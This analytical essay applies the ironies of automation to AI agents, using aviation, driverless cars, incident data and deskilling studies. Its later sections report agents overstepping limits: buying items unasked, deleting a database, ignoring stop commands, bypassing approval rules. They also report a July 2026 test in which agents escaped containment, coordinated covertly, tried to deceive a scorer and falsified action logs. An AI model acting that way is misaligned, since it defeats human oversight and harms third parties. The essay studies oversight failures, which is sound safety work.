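Four of the five claims have at least some support, yet flying has become much safer. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose crews flying by hand meet 100 dangerous situations per million flights and mishandle 1% of them, which gives one accident per million flights. Automation then prevents all but five of those situations, but crews are out of practice and mishandle 4% of the ones that remain. The accident rate falls to 0.2 per million, a fifth of what it was, even though each remaining situation is four times as likely to end in an accident.

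The claims therefore support less automation only if the harm from worse takeovers outweighs the benefit of having fewer of them. In aviation as a whole, the harm clearly has not outweighed the benefit.

Envelope protection is a bigger problem for Bainbridge's account. She expected designers to automate what they could and leave people with the rest. Avoiding a stall in an emergency was one of the hardest jobs left to pilots, and on fly-by-wire jets the computers largely took it over. Fatal loss of control is far rarer on those jets, even if the aircraft are not the only reason. When a US Airways A320 lost both engines to birds in 2009 and ditched in the Hudson River, the NTSB found that the aircraft's stall protection had helped.

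So the work left to people can change, and its most dangerous parts can shrink, although what remains may be even harder. Fewer crews now face a stall, but those who do may face it along with a sensor failure, as the crew of Air France 447 did.

### Taking a pilot out of the cockpit

Bainbridge thought designers could not remove the operator completely. Driverless metros, whose trains can stop and wait for help, show that designers can remove the onboard operator in some systems. Manufacturers have proposed a much smaller step for airliners, in which one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rests.

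A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, at least with today's cockpits, leaving one pilot at the controls while the other rests could not be shown to be as safe as having two. The pilot on duty might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and nobody would be there to catch their mistakes. The resting pilot might also need time to become fully alert after waking.

The study did not prove that leaving one pilot alone at the controls while the other rests is unsafe, and better equipment for detecting a sleeping or sick pilot could change the conclusion. It may be harder to ensure that the resting pilot can understand the situation quickly enough after being called back. The captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had two colleagues there to brief him, but he still could not work out what was happening. The plant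 operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves 15 to 30 minutes to learn what the process was doing before they took over.

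## What the record predicts for AI agents

Many programmers and office workers now have a job like the one Bainbridge described in process plants. They give an AI agent a task, approve some of its steps and check the result. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her paper to these workers point by point. He argues that an expert who used to do the work now watches an agent do it, gets out of practice and stops paying close attention because the agent is usually right. The next generation may never learn the work at all. He concedes that nobody can see the loss of skill yet, because people have only just begun using agents.

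Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them, and it keeps asking for permission, so users start approving them without reading. They also describe a feedback loop that the autopilots of the 1980s did not have. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The position paper presents no new data, and it cites evidence for some steps in the loop but none that the whole loop occurs.

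One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. Aviation suggests that people can adapt, but slowly and with a lot of help. Pilots got clearer autopilot rules and better stall training only years after crashes showed they were needed.

### Four predictions

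If AI agents follow the same course as aircraft, plants and railways, four things should happen:

1. Routine errors become rarer per task, as terrain collisions became rarer per flight.
2. Failures of supervision and misunderstood intentions make up a larger share of what still goes wrong, as when crews entered a number or a letter that the computer took to mean something else.
3. People get worse at doing or checking the work unaided, as pilots with little recent practice flew less accurately by hand.
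4. The remaining failures are rarer but costlier, because people trust the system with more and are less ready to step in.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fewer routine errors | Errors per task fall while checking stays as thorough | Error rates stay level or rise as agents improve | Good data for driverless cars, no comparable rate for agents in general |
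| 2. A larger share of supervision failures and misunderstandings | Their share rises in a complete sample of failures over several years | Their share stays level or falls | Anecdotes |
| 3. Less unaided skill | The same people do worse without AI after using it for months, compared with similar people who did not use it | Their unaided results hold steady or improve | Some data, with mixed results and little on agents |
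| 4. Rarer but costlier failures | Failures per task fall and the average loss per failure rises | The average loss stays level or falls | Anecdotes for agents, and data on aircraft and cars that support only "rarer" |

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest measured case, because their software learns much of its driving from data. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, compared its cars with human drivers. The study covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the US road safety agency and compared them with human crash rates on similar roads in the same areas.

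| Type of crash with a reported injury | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 96% lower |
| Involving pedestrians | 92% lower |
| Involving cyclists | 82% lower |
| Involving motorcyclists | 82% lower |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | No statistically significant difference |

Rear-end collisions make up a larger share of Waymo's injury crashes than of human drivers', but there is no good evidence that they happen more often. A driverless car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

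Waymo benefits from favorable results, and it chooses where its cars operate. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison does not show that the software is safer than a careful driver in a new car. But the differences are too large to be due to chance, and they are strong evidence for the first prediction in city driving. An agent doing office work has a less clearly defined task, and nobody has to report its errors to a regulator.

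Driverless cars also fail in ways that people rarely do. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by another company, Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

In December 2025 a power cut in the same city turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could cross junctions where the lights were out on their own, but they sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars blocked the streets. The cars had no drivers but still needed people to supervise them, and those people faced something close to an alarm flood.

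### Failures of supervision and misunderstood requests

The largest collection of evidence on the second prediction comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and picked out 979 that seemed to involve agents. After removing duplicates and reading the source reports for the rest, they kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system failed while dealing with people.

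Two researchers described what went wrong in 200 incidents, and the team grouped and regrouped the descriptions until it had 12 types of failure. An incident could belong to several types. The team also recorded whether a person was involved in each step (low autonomy) or the agent took the lead (high autonomy). Two researchers separately coded the same 139 incidents and agreed well.

The high-autonomy cases include failures that would be familiar to accident investigators:

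- A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31, charged to his card.
- A coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds, which left nobody time to stop it.
- A user watched an agent built on OpenClaw delete her email and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, without effect. She had to reach her computer to shut it down, and by then it had deleted more than 200 messages.
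- Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. It took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Wang and colleagues also include a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which assists a driver who is supposed to keep watching the road. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The driver had used the system regularly for months and had posted videos praising it.

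The published counts allow a rough comparison between the two levels of autonomy.

| Type of failure | Share of 453 low-autonomy incidents | Share of 242 high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System did more than the user thought they had asked for | 38% | 38% |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had consequences | 25% | 16% |
| No time to stop the action | 1% | 22% |
| User could not easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 10% | 15% |
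| Attempt to stop it or take over failed | 6% | 7% |

If these incidents were a fair sample, the evidence for the second prediction would be mixed. When the agent took the lead, people had much less chance to step in, but misunderstood requests were just as common and unnoticed errors were less common.

These incidents are not a fair sample, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences. Journalists are more likely to report a deleted database than a spreadsheet with a wrong total, and errors that nobody notices are never recorded. When the team checked 280 of the records it had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, it missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones. Its definition of an agent was also broad enough to include ordinary chatbots. The table compares different products, whereas the prediction is about how failures change as agents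 improve.

### Whether people lose skill

The best-known evidence on the third prediction comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, this raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had used AI performed without it.

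The researchers studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months or so before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

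The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The study had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The reason for the examination was also unknown for more than a third of patients.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and it would be surprising if much of their skill faded in three months. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the computer pointing things out. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so there is no sign in the study that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, though these were rare.

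We also have to weigh the fall in unaided detection against the gain from AI. Suppose a clinic's detection rate without AI fell 6 points, from 28.4% to 22.4%, and using AI added 8.1 points. If the gain adds to the old rate of 28.4%, the clinic finds adenomas in more patients overall than it did before AI, as long as it uses AI in at least 43% of examinations. If the gain adds to the new rate of 22.4%, the threshold is 74%.

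But an editorial in an endoscopy journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from working with the AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The largest gap was on finding and explaining errors in code, the skill people need most when they check an agent's work. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

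How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups were tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the higher scores may have come from stronger programmers asking better questions.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, as InfoQ (2026) points out, so it does not measure lasting skill. It also cannot show skill decay, because nobody had the skill to begin with. Its results are more relevant to Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, because users would not have to think about what to ask, but they did not test this.

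Larger trials suggest that the effect depends on whether people do the practice themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students. A basic GPT-4 tutor improved students' results on practice problems by 48%, but those who had used it then scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves, with feedback from an AI, and improved substantially.

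These studies provide data on the third prediction, but none followed people who supervised agents for months and then had to work without them.

### A better checker and a weaker backup

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of how a sensible organisation could end up with weak human checkers. It uses both people and an automated checker to look for one kind of error. Each adds evidence, and together they determine how well the organisation can tell an error from sound work:

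*d*² = 0.25 + human skill + checker quality

The 0.25 represents what people without special training could see. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, it detects a share Φ(*d* − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Checker quality is 2.25 for a weak checker and 16 for a strong one, and drops to zero when the checker fails.

Skill falls by 15% each period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation chooses the amount of practice or training that minimises the combined cost of providing it and of missed errors. The table shows the result after the checker has worked for a long time.

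| Checker | Human skill kept | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

When the strong checker works, *d*² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so *d* is 4.09 and the organisation detects 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, *d*² drops to 0.73 and the organisation detects 21.5% of errors.

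The organisation lets skill decline because skill adds little while a strong checker works. At a skill of 0.48, one extra unit raises detection by about 10 percentage points alongside the weak checker, but by only 0.2 points alongside the strong one. The organisation therefore stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. Once the checker fails, the organisation has a reason to rebuild skill, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

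In the model, nobody is complacent, and the organisation bears the full consequences of its mistakes. It is better off over the long run with the strong checker, because it misses 8.8% of all errors, compared with 15.0% with the weak one. During failures, however, it misses 41.3% of errors with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. Similarly, aviation has fewer emergencies overall, but crews are less prepared for some of those that remain.

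These percentages are not forecasts. Gan and Gan chose the parameters to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- Human skill and the checker can largely replace each other. If a better tool makes expertise more useful, the organisation may keep more of it.
- The organisation knows at once that the checker has failed. The crew of Turkish Airlines 1951 did not realise in time that their automatic throttle was acting on a false altimeter reading, and an organisation that is equally unaware of a failure would not start rebuilding.
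- Errors are no more common while the checker is down. A software update that disables the checker and also introduces errors would make the failure worse.
- The checker is out of action 20% of the time. If failures were rarer, the organisation would have even less reason to practise.

In the model, the organisation with the strong checker would have about 15% higher costs if it had to keep people ready to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed. To test the idea, Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to different teams in random order, then regularly planting known errors and measuring how many each team finds without the checker, but they report no such trial.

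### Rarer and costlier failures

Even the aviation record supports only the first half of the fourth prediction. Fatal accidents to large jets became much rarer, but they did not become deadlier. Boeing's figures show about 41 deaths on board per fatal accident in 2008–2017 and 36 in 2016–2025, or 42 if Air India 171 is included. Waymo's figures also count against the idea that accidents become more severe, because serious crashes fell by more than injury crashes as a whole.

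AI agents could still be different, because one mistake can spread to many users. Lovable, a service that builds software from written instructions, generated login code that let in unauthorized users and blocked authorized ones. Wang and colleagues report that more than 170 applications went online with this flaw, and that one exposed the records of 18,697 users. A human programmer could make the same mistake, but would be less likely to put it into 170 products before anyone noticed.

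Cases like this show that agent failures can do serious damage, but not whether failures are becoming more damaging on average. That would take records of the damage from each failure, including the small ones that never make the news. Showing that failures are becoming rarer would also take a count of the tasks agents complete, which an incident database doesn't contain.

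## Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

The four predictions were fewer routine errors, a larger share of supervision failures and misunderstandings, people less able to work without automation, and rarer but more severe failures. These predictions apply to AI agents only if agents resemble older automation in the ways that produced those results. Agents differ from older automation in at least six ways.

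| Difference | Aircraft | AI agents | Predictions it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Fixed and certified | Whatever the user asks for | 1 |
| Pace | Types serve for decades | Leading models last months | 1 and 3 |
| Exposure | The industry counts flights | No public count of tasks | 1 and 4 |
| Investigation | Independent, with mandatory reporting | Mostly up to the developer | 1 and 2 |
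| Independence | Most failures are separate | Copies of one model can fail together | 4 |
| Means | Follows rules its designers wrote | Can work out its own route to a goal | 2 and 4 |

### An open-ended job

An autopilot's altitude hold has one job, and regulators approve it after seeing it tested on that job. A user can ask the same AI agent to buy eggs or repair a program, so nobody could test it on every possible task. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research on supervising automation studied trained operators of fixed-function machines. The users of AI agents are ordinary people who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language.

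A flight is much the same task from one decade to the next, but people give better agents harder work, which weakens the first prediction. Suppose an agent gets 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard tasks wrong, and a tenth of its tasks are hard. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. A new version halves both error rates, so users trust it more, and half of the tasks they give it are now hard. The overall error rate rises to 5.5%, even though the agent is better at both easy and hard tasks.

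A defender of the analogy can reply that we should compare the same tasks over time, and then the rate does fall. Wang and colleagues also found all 12 of their types of failure at both low and high autonomy. This is only weak evidence that delegating more doesn't create new types, because their types are so broad that we would expect each to appear at both levels. A company can also make its agent more like an autopilot by giving it a narrower job, but the agent is then less useful.

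### Models that last months

AI models are replaced much faster than aircraft, so a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. This weakens the first prediction. The A320 entered service in 1988 and airlines still fly it, so Airbus could change its display after the Strasbourg crash and expect the lesson to be useful for decades. OpenAI's o4-mini was one of the company's leading models in 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol had taken its place by July 2026.

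Frequent new versions could also weaken the third prediction. If each one makes unfamiliar mistakes, users may stay suspicious and keep checking, as Wiener and Curry expected of people whose equipment often fails.

Someone defending the comparison could reply that developers can correct software quickly, as Airbus and the airlines did on about 6,000 aircraft within days in 2025. They could also reply that people still get less practice, because a new version does not give the work back to them. The first reply is weaker, because a new AI model is more than a correction and can introduce new faults.

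### Thirty million trials without a failure

Showing that a system is as safe as an airliner takes a great many trials. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, we need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For a rate of 0.1 per million, which lies between the fatal accident rates of Airbus's third and fourth generations, *n* is about 30 million flights. Airlines made 35.2 million jet flights in 2025, so that is about ten months of the world's jet traffic without a failure. If there was one failure, *n* would rise to about 47 million.

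| Trials with no failures | Failure rate we can rule out, per million |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 or more |
| 30,000 | 100 or more |
| 1 million | 3 or more |
| 30 million | 0.1 or more |

A popular agent might complete 30 million tasks fairly quickly. A model in use for six months would have to complete about 165,000 a day to reach that number. But someone also has to find out whether each task failed. When a new model arrives, the count has to start again unless there is good reason to think it fails in the same way as the old one.

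Public databases can't supply the number of failures either. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one database and 16 in a second, with only six in both. If incidents in the first database were no more likely than others to be in the second, this overlap would suggest about 53 such incidents in all (20 × 16 / 6), of which the databases had recorded 30. The true number is probably higher, because a famous incident is likely to be in both databases and an obscure one in neither.

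The first and fourth predictions are about failures per task, so this difference makes them hard to test but doesn't show that they are wrong. A defender of the comparison can reply that developers have records of what their agents do and could publish a count of tasks, as Waymo publishes its miles. Most tasks are also much less dangerous than a flight, and a failure rate of one in a thousand may be good enough for many of them.

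### The July 2026 incident

The other three differences are easier to judge from a real case. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It ran them in a closed environment and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

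*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, found a way to leave messages for each other in shared software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. It had missed earlier chances to see the problem. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using such messages. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to a test of the same kind, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared software. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed testing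 on 7 July.

### Who investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board could investigate Flight 401 and criticise Eastern without the airline's permission. No comparable body investigates AI agents. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, and three of their researchers spent six days at its offices.

OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards had worked and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they point out in the text. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing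 credits. They also admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

An online commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" instead. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. The French investigation of Air France 447, by comparison, took three years.

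Routine errors became rarer in aviation partly because investigators published their causes, so rival manufacturers and airlines could learn from them. Without similar published investigations of AI agents' errors, the first prediction is less likely to come true. The second is also harder to test, because outsiders often cannot tell a lapse in supervision from a fault in the model.

A defender of the comparison can reply that this difference comes from law and custom, and that governments could remove it by giving an investigator the necessary powers. A weaker reply is that agents leave better evidence than pilots do. Nobody could establish why the pilot of Flight 447 kept pulling back, while METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. But about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. There was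 also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and these made mistakes.

### Copies that fail together

The calculation of 30 million trials holds only if failures are independent. Suppose that tasks come in batches of 1,000, and that all the tasks in a batch succeed or fail together because one model handles them in the same way. Thirty million tasks are then only 30,000 independent trials. If none fails, we can rule out only a failure rate of 100 or more per million, a limit a thousand times weaker than if all the tasks were independent.

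At OpenAI, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it. Nearly all were copies of one model and they were reading each other's messages, so it is hard to say how much the shared model and the messages each contributed. At least one agent described the attack as malicious in its reasoning and did not join.

Using a second model as a checker may help less than hoped. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) cites research which found that the errors of different models become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable. METR's team had to analyse the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Similarly, the computers on the Lufthansa A321 relied on two frozen sensors instead of the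 one that was right.

This difference counts both for and against the fourth prediction. If failures come in bunches, a long period without failures is poor evidence that they are rare, but each bunch can do more damage than a single failure. A defender of the comparison can point out that aircraft share software too, and that regulators could ground every 737 MAX at once. OpenAI did something comparable when it shut down the research model and the models derived from it.

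### Automation that finds its own means

The most serious objection to the analogy is that an AI agent works out its own steps toward a goal, which older automation does not do. The 737 MAX's software followed a fixed rule, and when a crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor, the software had no other way to lower the nose and could not search for one. An agent may try another method if the first is blocked.

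The July test's 898 tasks included 198 that OpenAI had never seen a model solve, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 were 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve their task looked for another way to get a passing score.

Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motive mainly from the agents' written reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to deceive the scorer, the program that marks their answers, by finding out how it worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. But in their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. It did not, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

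OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as a search for solutions, but the two accounts overlap. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned the scorer as a reason and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI agent classified these reasons, and the researchers had no time to check its work carefully, so it is uncertain which motive was more common.

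This case weakens the second prediction, about supervision and misunderstandings. Supervision did fail at OpenAI. But many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued, so they had not misunderstood the request.

The objection also affects the fourth prediction, because safeguards are less effective against a system that keeps looking for a gap. An aircraft drifting towards a hill does not look for gaps in its terrain warning system's coverage. Suppose AI agents face three safeguards that each independently miss one attempt in 100. A single attempt has a one in a million chance of getting past all three, but if the agents make a million different attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

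Defenders of the comparison can reasonably point to the causes. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar workarounds. This looks like a specification error, the most common cause of the control-system failures that Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied. According to OpenAI, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. OpenAI made that measurement itself, and we can't tell from a relative fall how often the behaviour still occurs.

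But this answer only explains how people could have prevented the incident. An engineer can list in advance the positions in which a badly specified controller might put a valve, but nobody at OpenAI had a list of what hundreds of agents might try.

### Random errors or consistent ones

The objection matters less if agents mostly fail at random. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, wrote that a very intelligent system could go wrong by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no consistent goal. He and his colleagues later tried to measure which of these describes the errors of real models.

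Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, and runs from 0 (the model always makes the same mistake) to 1 (its mistakes follow no pattern).

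Researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. This was true even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although the two were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

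Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent usually can't average its actions in the real world. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect capable AI to sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online post, objects that the measure is a proportion and doesn't show how large the error is. In the programming tests, if a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model that passes a test with probability *p* has a bias² of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to 1 − *p*. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of that total, which is *p*. A model that fails one time in 100 therefore scores 99%, while a model that always fails scores zero, so a high score can mean that a model rarely makes mistakes.

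The post also criticizes the paper for largely assuming that models do not deliberately hide their aims. Another critique, *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main result but argues that incoherence covers at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit themselves. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they saw no meaningful gap between what the training rewarded and what its designers wanted. They worry that where such a gap exists, it will come to dominate the errors as models improve. The July incident seems to be a case of this. For days, hundreds of agents consistently pursued the same unintended goal, a passing score by any means, though their methods were much messier. Some agents crashed their own runs in experiments, and many had no clear idea how breaking into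 Hugging Face would help them.

Even if Hägele and colleagues are right about how agents will fail, those failures may not look much like the accidents of older automation. Given the same false sensor reading, the 737 MAX's software would have pushed the nose down every time, so engineers could reproduce the fault in a simulator. An agent that fails differently each time would be harder to test and repair.

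### Analysing the whole control system

Safety engineers have methods that do not depend on finding a broken part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of these, STAMP, to AI. STAMP is a model of how accidents happen that treats safety as a problem of control. A controller acts on a process, gets information about it from sensors, and has a picture of what the process is doing. An accident can happen when every part works as designed but the picture is wrong, as when the crew of Eastern 401 thought their autopilot was still holding altitude.

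STPA, the method of analysis based on this model, has four steps. Applied to the July incident, they might look like this:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that lead to them. Here the loss is a break-in at another company, and the dangerous state is an agent with uncontrolled access to the internet.
2. Map who or what controls the process and what information comes back. OpenAI's staff could stop a test, and they learned about it from monitoring tools.
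3. List the control actions that would be unsafe. Letting a test continue after an alert is one.
4. Work out why someone might take them. OpenAI says that the managers responsible for responding to incidents did not realise in early July what the messages between agents meant.

This method is useful for finding weak points in supervision, and it would help defend the analogy because it treats agents and older automation in the same terms. But Barrett and colleagues have so far worked through only one simple arrangement of controller and process. They leave systems with several agents for later work, do not address whether an AI pursues the goals its makers intended, and call it an open question whether the method would work for human-level general AI.

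The July incident involved many agents pursuing an unintended aim, so it falls outside what they have covered. An analyst could add the message board to the map now, but to include it beforehand, someone would have had to anticipate that the agents would build it in software meant for installing programs. The method also needs trustworthy information about the process. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified the records of their actions, which is a different problem from a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield.
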